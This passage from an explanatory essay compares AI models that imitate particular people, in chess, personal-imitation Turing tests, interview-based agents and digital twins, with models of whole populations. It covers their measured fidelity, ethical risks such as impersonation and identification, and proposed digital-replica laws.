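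The models did less well on openings than the table suggests. Some pairs had played only 25 real games, and a sample that small would differ from the simulated games even if the models were perfect. Hanna estimated that this alone would produce a distance of 0.38 for the generic players and 0.32 for the models that adjusted the top five moves. About half of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the personalised games being easier to match with a small sample. Even so, 0.44 is well above 0.32, so the models still failed to reproduce part of how the players open.

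Hanna can't tell whether the individual models were too crude or whether they missed something that depends on which two players meet. Elite players prepare for particular opponents, and someone may avoid a favourite opening against the one rival who knows it best. A model trained only on a player's games against other people couldn't account for this. The simulated players also couldn't resign or agree to a draw.

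### How far chess generalises

People are unusually easy to model in chess. A player chooses from a short list of legal moves, the site records every choice, and the board shows nearly everything the choice depends on. Ratings also give population-level models a good measure of ability, which few other activities have. The gains in chess are therefore a poor guide to how much an individual-level model would add elsewhere. It might add more where people differ in taste as well as skill, but it would usually have far fewer choices to learn from.

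Even in chess, a program can match a player's moves without passing for the player. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues also trained Allie to predict how long a person would think and when they would resign. Its predicted thinking times correlated with the real ones at 0.70, and it resigned in 86 per cent of the positions where a human did. But the people who played against it knew it was a program. The researchers suggest a proper Turing test in which players wouldn't know whether their opponent was a program, which would be close to Turing's own experiment of 1948.

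The finding about mistakes probably applies beyond chess, since people can be equally good at many other things while making different mistakes. The method behind Maia4All may also apply more widely. Tang and colleagues tried a version of it on writing, training a language model on 100 authors with long records before adapting it to authors with little text. In one comparison, this lowered the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words it was choosing between, from 16.8 to 16.5. That is a small gain. Predicting the next word is a harsher test of a model of a writer than predicting a move is of a model of a player, because a person can give the same answer in many different words, while two different chess moves are always different choices.

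## Simulating one particular person in words

Counting exact matches suits chess better than conversation, so some researchers ask people who know the person to judge whether a model sounds like that person. Others give the person and the model the same multiple-choice questions and count how often their answers match.

Either way, the aim is to measure how accurately the model matches the person. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) calls this accuracy the model's fidelity.

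### Judges who know the person

Turing's interrogator doesn't need to know either player, but someone who has never met the person a model imitates can judge only whether its replies sound human, or sound like that type of person. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) therefore treats fidelity to one person and general human-likeness as separate criteria. A chatbot playing a fictional character, for example, can seem human without resembling anyone. The strongest test of fidelity needs a judge who knows the person, and the result still depends on the judge, since a spouse may notice things a colleague would miss.

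In an early experiment, released in 2023, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett to imitate him. They then asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions. The model answered each question four times, and the researchers kept every answer. Judges had to pick Dennett's answer out of the five, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

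Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer 51 per cent of the time, the score they would have got by recognising it in about 39 per cent of cases and guessing in the rest. On two of the ten questions, they chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. A group of 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. Another 98 people, recruited from the general public, were asked which answer came from a human philosopher and did little better than chance.

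The experts' score makes the model look slightly better than it was, because the model had four chances per question to produce an answer more typical of Dennett than the one he happened to write that day. The judges also couldn't ask follow-up questions.

In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared friends with strangers as judges. A volunteer gave them about ten years of private messages, from which they built several models. They also collected the volunteer's replies to 60 prompts, half small talk and half about opinions. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real reply and the models' replies by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Five strangers did the same with only a basic profile of the volunteer.

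The friends ranked the real reply first more often than any model's. The strangers preferred one model's replies to the real ones, by a wider margin than chance would explain. They were probably choosing what they expected someone with that profile to say, which wasn't always what the volunteer said.

The models also failed in different ways. Fine-tuning on the messages helped a model write like the volunteer, while looking up relevant old messages helped it give the volunteer's opinions. Models that did both were the most convincing to friends. All of them used Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, so a larger one might have done better.

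### Conversations among friends

In Shi, Jimenez and colleagues' *IMPersona* (2025), the judges could talk to the model. The researchers modelled 12 people and recruited 114 of those people's acquaintances, including some family members, as judges. After each three-minute conversation, the judge said whether they had been talking to the person they knew or an AI.

| Player | Judged to be the real person |
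|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with a sample chat and memories | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a sample chat and memories | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 500 examples, with memories | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on all usable messages, without memories | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on all usable messages, with memories | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

Judges met one player at a time, so the score to compare with is 71 per cent rather than 50. The best model fell well short of that, though it fooled acquaintances in more than four conversations out of ten. The Llama model was far smaller than the GPT and Claude models, but it was trained on thousands of the person's messages. The other two had only a short sample of the person's style, and judges could spot them by their excessive enthusiasm. Adding the "memories", which were summaries of events in the person's past messages, raised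 the best Llama model's score by only two points. That gain could easily be chance, so most of the model's success came from writing like the person.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) restores Turing's three-player format. In its Personal Imitation Game, the interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with the target human and an impersonator, and must identify the target. Because all the players know one another, a human impersonator can use what they know of the target as a friend.

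The researchers first ran the game without any AI, using ten groups of three friends. Interrogators picked the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57 per cent, which is not significantly better than guessing. They had little evidence to judge by, because the players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant down from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules barred unrelated personal questions such as "What did I give you for your birthday last year?"

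The AI impersonator was Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, imitating the paper's lead author. Its prompt contained his personality scores, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, the system searched an archive of 434,085 messages from his conversations and added the 50 most relevant extracts. The interrogators were friends who had known him for two to 13 years, and the researchers didn't tell them that an AI was playing.

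When the AI competed with another friend who was imitating the author, interrogators mistook the AI for the author in seven of ten rounds. When it competed with the author himself, they picked the author in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance. With seven wins in 20, the AI therefore passes under the indistinguishability rule, but mainly because there were so few rounds. The author was also typing in two chats at once, which may have made him write less like himself.

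Even a large experiment of this kind would be hard to interpret if interrogators could not tell two human friends apart. A chatbot with none of the author's data would be a useful check, as ELIZA was in Jones and Bergen's games. If it did as well as the full system, the personal archive would not explain the system's success.

Five of the seven interrogators who chose the AI over the author said they had relied on writing style. Others thought the style was overdone. One noticed too many emojis, and another said that the author does write "let's gooooo", but usually at the end of a conversation. One interrogator called the supposed author incompetent and became suspicious when he didn't push back. The system had copied habits that were easy to see in the author's messages but had not learned when he used them.

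### Agreement with the person, and the person's agreement with themselves

Multiple-choice questions allow much larger tests. The best-known one, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), modelled 1,052 Americans. Each person first spoke with an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life story and their views on society. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. To create an "agent" for a person, the researchers put the whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

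The people and their agents then answered the same questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. They also completed a personality questionnaire and played economic games for money. Two weeks later the people did this again, so the researchers could measure how consistent their responses were.

The agents chose the same survey answer as the person 68.85 per cent of the time, while people repeated their own answers 81.25 per cent of the time. Park and colleagues divided one figure by the other to get what they call normalised accuracy:

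68.85 ÷ 81.25 = 0.85.

The 85 per cent figure means that the agents matched people's answers 85 per cent as often as people matched their own, not that the agents got 85 per cent of the answers right. Agents that had only demographic facts (age, gender, race and political ideology) scored 71 per cent on the same measure.

In a later revision, the researchers repeated the study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to interview questions. They also tried giving the agent the person's answers to other survey questions. The right-hand column shows each figure divided by 79.5, the people's consistency on the remaining questions.

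| Source of the prediction | Same answer as the person | Divided by the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer in the whole sample | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Agent with demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Agent with the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Agent with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

The top row shows that giving the most popular answer to every question, for every person, would yield a normalised accuracy of 0.75, so much of a high score has nothing to do with the individual. It is more useful to compare how far the agents improve on the most common answer. The person's own consistency is 20.2 percentage points above it. The demographic agents gained 1.1 of those points, the interview agents gained 10.1, and the agents with both interviews and surveys gained 13.5, or about two thirds.

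Demographic facts might be somewhat more useful than this suggests, because the agents given them did not have the rest of the sample's answers. A population-level model with both the demographics and those answers would be a stronger baseline. Even so, a gain of ten points or more is good evidence that the interviews contained information about individuals that the models could use.

Much of that information was easy to obtain. When the researchers deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. They estimate that an interview contains the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to another four. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. For the other half of the questions, the model had to rely on what people in general would say.

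### Why a score of 1.0 is not perfection

A model's normalised accuracy can exceed 1.0. In the earlier group, whose members all choose A at random 60 per cent of the time, people repeat their own choices only 52 per cent of the time. A model that always predicts A is right 60 per cent of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 60 ÷ 52, or 1.15, while a model that behaves exactly like the person scores only 1.0.

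The best forecaster of a person is therefore not the best imitation. Brunet proposes that a long-term copy should instead match the range of responses a person might give, each with the right probability, which he calls climate fidelity. The copy need not say what the person says on a particular day, just as a climate model need not predict that day's weather. Turing had the same idea in his letter about "random samples" of behaviour.

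This is hard to measure. Two sittings provide only two answers to each question, far too few to estimate a person's probabilities. Asking 50 times would not help much either, because people would remember their earlier answers.

### Personality and money

The interviews also helped the agents predict personality scores. The questionnaire scores five traits, such as extraversion, from 1 to 5. Giving everyone the sample's average scores would produce an average error of 0.65 points, and demographic agents did no better. The error was 0.57 points for agents with the interview and 0.47 for agents with both interview and survey answers, compared with 0.30 for the people themselves when they answered again two weeks later.

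In the economic games, however, the agents did about as well as simply predicting the average choice for everyone. In one of these games, a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with someone else. Across the games, on a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the average gave an error of 0.28. Agents had errors of 0.27 with demographic facts, 0.28 with the interview and 0.29 with everything. People's own choices changed by only 0.21 between sittings, so there were consistent individual differences that the agents didn't learn from the interviews or surveys.

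Park and colleagues found that the agents' choices were too close to those that would earn the most money. They suggest that an interview may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money is at stake. Data on what people do may therefore be more useful here than longer interviews.

### Digital twins and new questions

Other researchers call such models digital twins. Olivier Toubia and colleagues created a public set from more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. On questions not used to build them, the twins were 72 per cent accurate, which was 88 per cent of the people's own consistency when they answered the same questions again.

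Peng, Gui and colleagues, including Toubia, then gave the twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring by algorithm and willingness to share a news article. The twins, which ran on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions.

Peng and colleagues measured a twin's accuracy by how close its answer was to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one of a possible six steps, so its accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. For each question, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did too.

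| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (answers chosen at random, without a language model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, compared with 0.629 for random answers, and adding hundreds of personal answers to the 14 demographic facts barely raised accuracy. The correlation improved but was still weak at 0.20, so the twins' answers accounted for only about 4 per cent (0.20 squared) of the variation among people.

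People's inconsistency can't explain a figure that low. Suppose random changes meant that their answers to a question correlated at only 0.5 between one sitting and the next. If a model predicted each person's usual answer, its predictions would still correlate at about 0.7 with the answers people gave on one occasion.

### How accuracy and correlation come apart

High accuracy and low correlation can occur together when most people answer alike. Suppose 100 people rate the importance of clean hospitals from 1 to 7. Ninety answer 7 and ten answer 6. Their twins also give ninety 7s and ten 6s, but only one of the ten people who answered 6 has a twin that did the same. Eighteen twins are then wrong by one step each, for an accuracy of 0.97. The correlation is zero because people whose twins answered 6 were no more likely than the others to answer 6 themselves.

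Peng and colleagues give an example of the opposite case, in which correlation improves but accuracy doesn't. One person answers 2 and another with similar demographics answers 4. Twins built from demographics both answer 3, so each is wrong by one step. Twins built from the full data answer 3 and 5, so each is still wrong by one step, but they put the two people in the right order. A researcher who wants to know which people feel more strongly would prefer the second pair.

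Peng and colleagues also calculated correlations differently, by comparing different people's answers to the same question. They point out that Park and colleagues compared one person's answers to different questions, which usually gives a higher figure. Almost everyone rates a holiday above a visit to the dentist, so a model that gave identical ratings for everybody would correlate well with each person's ratings, even though it could not tell any two people apart. This probably explains why Park and colleagues' demographic agents had a correlation of 0.73 for personality even though their errors were as large as those from giving everyone the average scores.

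### Why the two projects disagree

The two projects reach different conclusions partly because Park and colleagues emphasise agreement with a person's answers, while Peng and colleagues emphasise differences between people. But they also disagree on a point they measured in similar ways. Peng and colleagues found that a twin's answers were closer to those of the same language model given no personal information than to the person's, which they call insufficient individuation.

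Park and colleagues checked for this problem in their revision, using 200 participants. Their demographic agents had it, agreeing with a generic simulation 75 per cent of the time and with the person 61 per cent. Agents given the interview and survey answers did not, agreeing with the generic simulation 64 per cent of the time and with the person 73 per cent. These agents' answers also varied more, with a standard deviation 87 per cent as large as the real one, compared with 70 per cent for the demographic agents.

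A better language model may be part of the reason, but when Peng and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation never rose above 0.23. The choice of questions probably matters more. Park and colleagues' most accurate agents had seen the person's other answers to the survey they were predicting, and attitudes on related subjects tend to go together. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations, where a person's earlier results on personality tests or reasoning puzzles may be little help. The failure in the economic games also fits this explanation, because Park and colleagues' agents had plenty of data about each person but little about how that person behaves with money.

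Park and two of his co-authors have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind. They collected their data before founding the company but revised the paper afterwards. An independent team could settle much of the disagreement by testing Park and colleagues' agents on the new questions from Peng and colleagues.

### Models of people in general

Centaur, described in *Nature* in 2025, is a population-level model of behaviour in psychology experiments. Its developers fine-tuned a Llama model on the pooled choices of more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicts what a participant will choose next, given the instructions and that participant's earlier choices. It can therefore adapt to someone during an experiment, much as Maia-3 can during a game of chess, but it has no lasting model of any individual.

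Accurate predictions of this kind don't show that Centaur reaches its choices the way people do. They also don't show that it would behave like a person if it completed an experiment alone, because its own earlier choices would then replace the participant's real ones, and small errors could accumulate. A model that predicts well is still useful, even if nobody understands how it works. If it predicts choices that a psychological theory can't, the theory must be missing something.

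In chess, a model trained on many people was a good starting point for modelling one of them. Peng and colleagues tried the same approach with digital twins built on Centaur, which was also trained on many people. These twins did worse than those built on GPT. Peng and colleagues suggest that Centaur's underlying Llama model may have been too weak, or that their questions and format were too different from Centaur's training data. The result is therefore weak evidence against the general approach.

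For some purposes, a model needs no information about identifiable people. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model built without interviews or individual training records. On survey questions it had not seen, the total variation distance between its answers and the real ones was 0.045, which means that fewer than one answer in 20 would have to change for the totals to match. The distance was 0.056 for a method that used the national figure. This measure compares only totals, so it would be the same if the model had given every person's answer to somebody else.

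## Arguments for imitating individuals and for imitating populations

A model that attributes one person's answer to another may still be adequate for some uses. A council forecasting how many people will use a new bus route can ignore such errors because it needs only the total, but a pupil will get the wrong lessons if a tutoring model confuses her with a classmate. Most arguments about whether to imitate individuals or populations depend on how the model will be used. Others concern the people being imitated and apply however useful the model is.

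### Arguments for an individual target

One argument for imitating individuals counts against imitating averages, but not against imitating populations. It assumes that a machine meant to behave like a person should behave as some person might. A combination of averages often matches nobody, as Daniels found when he looked for an average airman, so the machine should not copy the average. Copying a real person avoids this problem, but so does drawing a whole person from the population's full distribution, as with the coffee drinkers.

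Teaching gives more direct support for imitating individuals. Teachers help most by correcting the mistakes a pupil actually makes, and pupils with the same score may make different ones. Suppose two children learning subtraction each get six questions out of ten right. For 52 − 38, which is 14, one answers 26 because he always takes the smaller digit from the larger. The other answers 24 because she borrows from the tens column but forgets to reduce it. A model of the average pupil can show how often such questions go wrong, but the teacher needs to know which mistake each child makes. Similarly, an assistant that drafts someone's letters needs to write as that person does.

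To choose tomorrow's questions, a teacher has to predict how a pupil will answer them. A list of the pupil's past mistakes is not enough, because it covers only questions the pupil has already met. The teacher needs a model of the pupil, even if nobody ever talks to it. *Mimetic Models*, by McIlroy-Young and colleagues, describes personalisation, which means learning about users in order to respond well to them, as a kind of mirror image of imitation, which means responding as the user would. A tutor's job is to respond to the pupil, but predicting the pupil's answers takes imitation. It is still uncertain how much such a model helps. McIlroy-Young and colleagues showed that their chess models could predict players' mistakes, but did not test whether players who trained on those mistakes improved.

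Pooling can also hide minorities. If a model gives everyone the most common answer, it will be wrong about everyone who differs. Suppose a program writes to 1,000 customers, of whom 950 put their family name last and 50, who are Hungarian, put it first. If the program follows the majority, it will be right about 95 per cent of customers but wrong about all the Hungarians, and its developers may not notice because the overall figure is so high. A model of each customer would get all 50 right.

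A population-level model with data on which customers were Hungarian would do the same. Individual-level models may even serve minorities worse when data are scarce, because they usually start from a model of everyone. A person who is unlike most people then has to supply more data before the model's predictions fit her rather than the majority.

The last argument is that developers can check a model of a living person by asking that person the same questions, whereas nobody can question the average person. The person can also object that she would never say what the model said. However, researchers can check a model of a population with a survey, and a survey's totals are usually steadier than one person's answers. Some individuals are also dead and cannot be questioned. McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine a model of Bobby Fischer playing the 1975 world championship match that he forfeited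 to Anatoly Karpov, and a model of Nora Joyce rewriting the letters to her husband James that their grandson burned. Developers could test these models on surviving games and letters, but could not check the models' versions of the forfeited match or the burned letters, which are what people most want to know about.

### Scarce data and changeable people

An individual-level model needs many examples of one person doing the same kind of thing, and few people leave that many. Even on Lichess, hardly anyone has played the thousands of games that fine-tuning needed. Newer methods need only 20 games or a two-hour interview, but they rely largely on what a model has learned about other people, so the shortage of examples is still a problem for a model built from one person's data alone. The records may also cover only part of someone's life. A model trained on a woman's work email has no examples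 of how she talks to her children.

Another objection to imitating an individual is that the same person varies over time. Park and colleagues' participants repeated only about four in five of their survey answers two weeks later. Under Brunet's idea of climate fidelity, a good copy can vary as much as the person does, which answers the objection when the variation is random.

Lasting change is harder to deal with. Suppose a woman became a vegetarian two years ago and her messages go back ten years. If she wrote about restaurants equally often throughout, 80 per cent of those messages date from when she ate meat, and a model that gave them all equal weight would often choose meat dishes. Its developer could use only the last two years of messages, but would then lose 80 per cent of the data.

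### Models that act in a person's place

*Mimetic Models*, by McIlroy-Young and colleagues, discusses some objections that would remain even if data were plentiful and people never changed. It defines a mimetic model as an algorithm that learns from one person's data in some domain, such as chess or email, and can predict and simulate that person's behaviour in new situations there. The model has to produce new behaviour and respond to other people or a changing environment. A fake video of a politician usually doesn't qualify, because its makers fix the content in advance. A system that recommends films doesn't qualify either, because it predicts what a user will like but doesn't act in the user's place.

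They distinguish four roles, which the table illustrates with a company that copies its most popular tutor.

| Role | Meaning | In the tutoring company |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The person the model imitates | The tutor |
| Creator | Whoever builds the model | A software firm |
| Operator | Whoever uses the model | The company |
| Interactor | Whoever deals with the model | A pupil |

McIlroy-Young and colleagues are most interested in problems that remain when nobody is deceived and everyone knows which players are models.

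One problem with imitating individuals is that people could practise against a model of an opponent before meeting them. A chess player could try a move against the model, take it back and try another, or have a superhuman chess program search the model for weaknesses. Players already study their rivals' published games, and McIlroy-Young and colleagues leave open whether a model would work better. If it does, a match is less fair when only one player has a model.

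Rehearsing a job interview with a model of the interviewer can help both sides, since an applicant who learns to describe her experience clearly makes the interviewer's work easier. But she might also learn from the model that the interviewer likes baseball, has two dogs and went through a difficult divorce, and use this to win sympathy. People usually discover such things by revealing something about themselves. With a model, the applicant can try as many approaches as she likes while the interviewer learns nothing about her. McIlroy-Young and colleagues think this kind of rehearsal may require the interviewer's consent even if all the training data was public, because the applicant can use the model to see how the interviewer would react to each approach.

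A model can also replace the person it imitates. The tutoring company might use the copy when the tutor is ill, find that customers are just as satisfied, and stop employing her. It might then replace its other tutors with copies of her. Most worries about automation concern people whose work is generic, but this tutor is at risk because customers like what is distinctive about her. She could agree to the copy in return for a fee, which would meet her objection but would not help the other tutors, who have no say in her contract.

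The tutor's reputation is also at risk, because pupils may think worse of her if the model is rude. McIlroy-Young and colleagues argue that this risk can increase with the model's accuracy. When a model is usually accurate, people are likely to assume that the real person would have been rude too, whereas they don't take a crude caricature seriously.

Finally, people can copy themselves. A chess coach could let hundreds of students play against a model of him and charge less than for a game in person. Since the coach is both the target and the operator, and perhaps the creator too, his consent is not in doubt. The students may still want to know whether they are playing the coach or the model.

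### Bias, impersonation and identification

A faithful copy reproduces its target's unfair behaviour and can affect far more people. Suppose a recruiter reads 20 applications a day and unfairly rejects one. A copy that reads 2,000 a day will unfairly reject 100. If several employers use the same copy, it will reject the same people at each one, whereas another human recruiter might have given them a chance.

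Bias is easier to find in a model than in a person. An employer can submit the same application to a model 1,000 times, changing only the name, which a human recruiter would not tolerate. The employer can then correct any bias the test reveals. The correction makes the model a less faithful copy of human recruiters, but the employer has no reason to preserve their prejudice.

Mimetic models also make impersonation easier. A scammer could imitate someone's friend in a long correspondence before asking for money. And if a model predicts one person's behaviour better than other people's, it can help identify that person as the owner of an anonymous account.

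McIlroy-Young and colleagues calculated how many chess moves are enough to identify a player in a simplified case. There are n candidates, and each has a model. A model predicts other players' moves correctly with probability p and its own player's moves with the slightly higher probability p(1 + ε). If the predictions are independent and p is at least one half, the right model will make the most correct predictions with probability at least 1 − δ when the number of moves is greater than

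(24/ε²) × [ln n + ln(1/δ)].

With 400 candidates, ε = 0.1 and a required success rate of 90 per cent, the formula gives about 19,900 moves. This is a cautious figure, and in their experiment 100 games, or a few thousand moves, were nearly always enough. The number of candidates matters little, because ln n grows slowly. For four million candidates the formula gives about 42,000 moves, only about twice as many. Being one of a large crowd is therefore less protection than it seems, provided that somebody has a model of everyone in the crowd.

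These dangers don't rule out imitating individuals. Swindlers already impersonate people without models of them, and a bank can verify its customers without relying on how they write. A model that helps one pupil can be kept private. But the dangers are a good reason to give the person being imitated some control over who makes and uses the model.

### What the law on digital replicas covers

Several governments have proposed giving people more control over copies of themselves, mainly copies of their faces and voices. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* would give everyone a property right over highly realistic digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. As introduced in May 2026, the bill would let a living adult license a replica for at most ten years at a time, in a signed agreement that includes a reasonably specific description of its uses. A child's licence would last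 at most five years, end at 18 and need a court's approval. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the bill in June, and Mondaq's *Senate Committee Advances Bill To Protect Name, Image, Likeness And Voice* (2026) describes it as still covering only voice and visual likeness.

Denmark's government introduced a bill in October 2026 that also covers movements. The bill would generally prohibit publishing realistic imitations of people without their consent until 50 years after their death, and the publisher would have to prove consent, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Does Owning Your Own Face Need a Law?* (2026). Satire, parody and political or social criticism would stay legal unless they were seriously harmful misinformation, as Euronews reports in *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

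China's internet regulator went further in draft rules published in April 2026. The rules require explicit consent before anyone uses a person's likeness, voice or other personal data to create a "digital human", as Li reports in *Draft rules to regulate digital human services* (2026). The definition of that term, translated in CTILS's *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026), comes closer to a mimetic model because it mentions interaction and personality, but it still requires a virtual image that simulates human appearance.

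A model that only plays chess or writes email like someone does not reproduce that person's face or voice, so it would probably fall outside all three proposals. Even if the model did have a face, the American and Danish bills might not cover practising with it in private, because they mainly concern making replicas available to the public. For example, an applicant who built a talking copy of her interviewer and rehearsed with it at home would not have published anything. Other laws may still apply. The European Commission's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) lists data protection and personality rights among the rules that can be relevant to digital imitations.

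Consent is also harder to give for a model than for a recording. An actor can watch a finished scene before approving it, but nobody can review everything a model will say, so the ability to withdraw consent matters more. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), the Chinese draft would let users withdraw consent, and the digital human would then be cancelled unless the parties had agreed otherwise. The Danish bill would let people withdraw consent to future publication, although contracts might affect this. The American bill limits how long a licence lasts, but recordings made under the licence could stay in use afterwards. The time limit makes particular sense for a mimetic model, because after ten years an unchanged model would still imitate the person as they were ten years earlier.

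### Arguments for a population target

A population is a steadier target than a person because individual changes tend to cancel out. If 1,000 people each independently say yes with probability 0.6, the share who say yes will typically be within about 1.5 percentage points of 60 per cent, however often individuals change their answers. But the changes don't cancel out if a war or a sharp rise in prices pushes everyone in the same direction. What people consider normal also changes, and Kabbach asks whether researchers may be altering human intelligence by trying to model it.

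Privacy is another reason to model populations, since the model needs only pooled behaviour, not names. This protection weakens as the description of a group becomes more detailed. Suppose a town has 10,000 people, and a model uses independent yes-or-no facts, each true of half the residents. Thirteen such facts narrow the group to about one person (10,000 ÷ 2^13 ≈ 1.2), so a prediction about the group becomes a prediction about an individual, even without a name.

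Population-level models also suit forecasting and policy, because planners often need only totals. To decide how many nurses it needs for winter, a hospital has to estimate how many people will catch flu, but not which people. However, the total is not enough when a policy affects people differently. A fuel tax that costs households £100 a year on average might cost 90 of every 100 households £50 and the other ten £550. A minister who knew only the average would underestimate the complaints from those ten. This is a good reason to model the full distribution, which doesn't require modelling each household.

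Finally, many machines serve strangers. A ticket machine has no records of a visitor who has just arrived in the country, so its designer has to rely on what people in general do. Conversational software can start to adapt after a few exchanges, as Maia-3 does during a game of chess, but its first message has to work for anyone. Its designer should follow Daniels's advice about doorways and allow for the range of people who might use it.

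### What pooling does to people who differ

The main objection to population targets is that the majority of whoever is in the sample becomes the norm. The usual remedy is to give more weight to underrepresented groups, which corrects the average but can't make one answer suit everybody. Suppose half of a town's adults are students and half are pensioners, but a survey reaches 80 students and 20 pensioners. Twenty per cent of the students and 70 per cent of the pensioners prefer a phone call to a text message. Without weighting, the survey finds that 30 per cent of people prefer calls, and weighting corrects this to 45 per cent. Because that is still a minority, a system that follows the majority will text everyone, including the 70 per cent of pensioners who prefer calls.

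A related objection is that using an average as the standard means treating differences from it as errors. Statisticians do use that word for the gap between a prediction and a person's actual result. Kabbach sees Quetelet's influence in psychologists' habit of removing outliers and in the body mass index, once called the Quetelet index, which labels people below the normal range "underweight" and those above it "overweight". The index is an imperfect example, because doctors choose the normal range with health in mind, and in many countries the average adult is above it.

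Calling a difference from the average an error is harmless in a calculation, but it does harm when people use the average to correct one another or build software that does, such as a spelling checker that underlines every dialect word. A researcher who models the whole distribution treats the same differences as information.

Kabbach's deeper objection is that there is more to being human than being normal, so a model of the average mind can't explain the human mind. Speaking English shows that someone has the capacity for language, but people who speak only Welsh have it too. The objection is right, but it applies equally to individual targets. We would learn no more about the capacity for language from a perfect model of one English speaker than from a model of the average one.

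### Between one person and everyone

One compromise between imitating one person and imitating everyone is to model subgroups, such as women in their thirties in one region. People in smaller groups are usually more alike, but there is less data on each group. Dividing 1,000 survey participants by sex, five age bands and ten regions gives 100 groups of about ten people. In a group of ten, a result of 60 per cent is typically off by about 15 percentage points, ten times as much as in the whole sample. A model that gives every member of a subgroup the majority's answer also leaves out the minority in that subgroup.

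Modelling the full distribution of human answers keeps the answers given by minorities. This works well for simulating a population, but it can't show which answer a particular person would give.

The most flexible compromise is a shared model adjusted to each person. A simple version estimates how often someone does something by combining that person's record with everyone else's:

estimate = (n × person's rate + k × population's rate) ÷ (n + k).

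Here n is the number of times the developer has observed the person, and k is the number of observations the population's rate counts as. The value of k should be large if people are much alike and small if they differ a lot. The estimate starts at the population's rate and moves towards the person's own rate as n grows. Suppose people end 20 per cent of their emails with "Cheers", and k is 10. If a new user does so in four of her first five emails, the estimate for her is (4 + 2) ÷ 15, or 40 per cent. If she reaches 80 out of 100, it rises to (80 + 2) ÷ 110, or about 75 per cent.

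In chess, the fine-tuned copies of Maia served the same purpose. With a shared model, people with few records still get predictions close to the majority's behaviour, even if they behave differently.

### A chess tutor, a policy survey and an email assistant

The best target depends on what the user needs to know or do, as three examples show.

| Use | Most suitable target | Typical failure with the wrong target |
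|---|---|---|
| Chess tutor | One player, compared with others at the same level | Lessons on mistakes the player doesn't make |
| Policy survey | The full distribution, including subgroups | A correct average that gives the wrong forecast |
| Email assistant | One person writing to a particular recipient | A polite message that the person would never send |

A chess tutor needs a model of the pupil, but it also needs a population-level model for comparison. Suppose the tutor is choosing among three practice positions, and the two models give these chances of a serious mistake:

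| Position | Model of the pupil | Model of players at the same level |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 55% |
| B | 50% | 10% |
| C | 5% | 40% |

A tutor using only the pupil's own model would choose A, where she is most likely to go wrong. But most players at her level go wrong there too, so A may be too hard for her yet. Position B is better because her peers usually avoid the mistake, which suggests she can learn to. The population-level model alone would rank B last, although B is the most useful of the three. If the pupil is new and has played only 20 games, the tutor should rely mostly on mistakes that are common at her level and adjust as she plays more.

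For a policy survey, the full distribution of responses is the best target. Suppose a council wants to know how many of 100 households would buy a yearly permit for garden waste. Fifty would pay up to £20, thirty up to £50 and twenty up to £150, so the average is £55. At £60, a model in which every household is average predicts no sales, but twenty households will buy a permit. At £50, the model predicts 100 sales, but only fifty households will buy one. The full distribution gives the right answer at both prices, and breaking it down by income would show whether poorer households were going without.

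Individual-level models of all 100 households could give the same totals, but the council doesn't need to know who would buy a permit. Finding that out also wouldn't require a two-hour interview with each household, since the interviewer could just ask about the permit. Whatever model the council uses, it should survey some real residents as a check, because simulated people tend to agree with one another too much.

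An email assistant should imitate its user, because people will read its messages as hers. The developer should adjust a shared model both to her and to the kind of person she is writing to. Suppose half of her emails go to clients and open with "Dear", and half go to her family and have no greeting. A model that matched her overall habits but ignored the recipient would leave out the greeting in half of its emails to clients and open half of its emails to her family with "Dear". The assistant should learn her style only from messages she wrote, because the other people whose messages are in her archive have not consented to being imitated.

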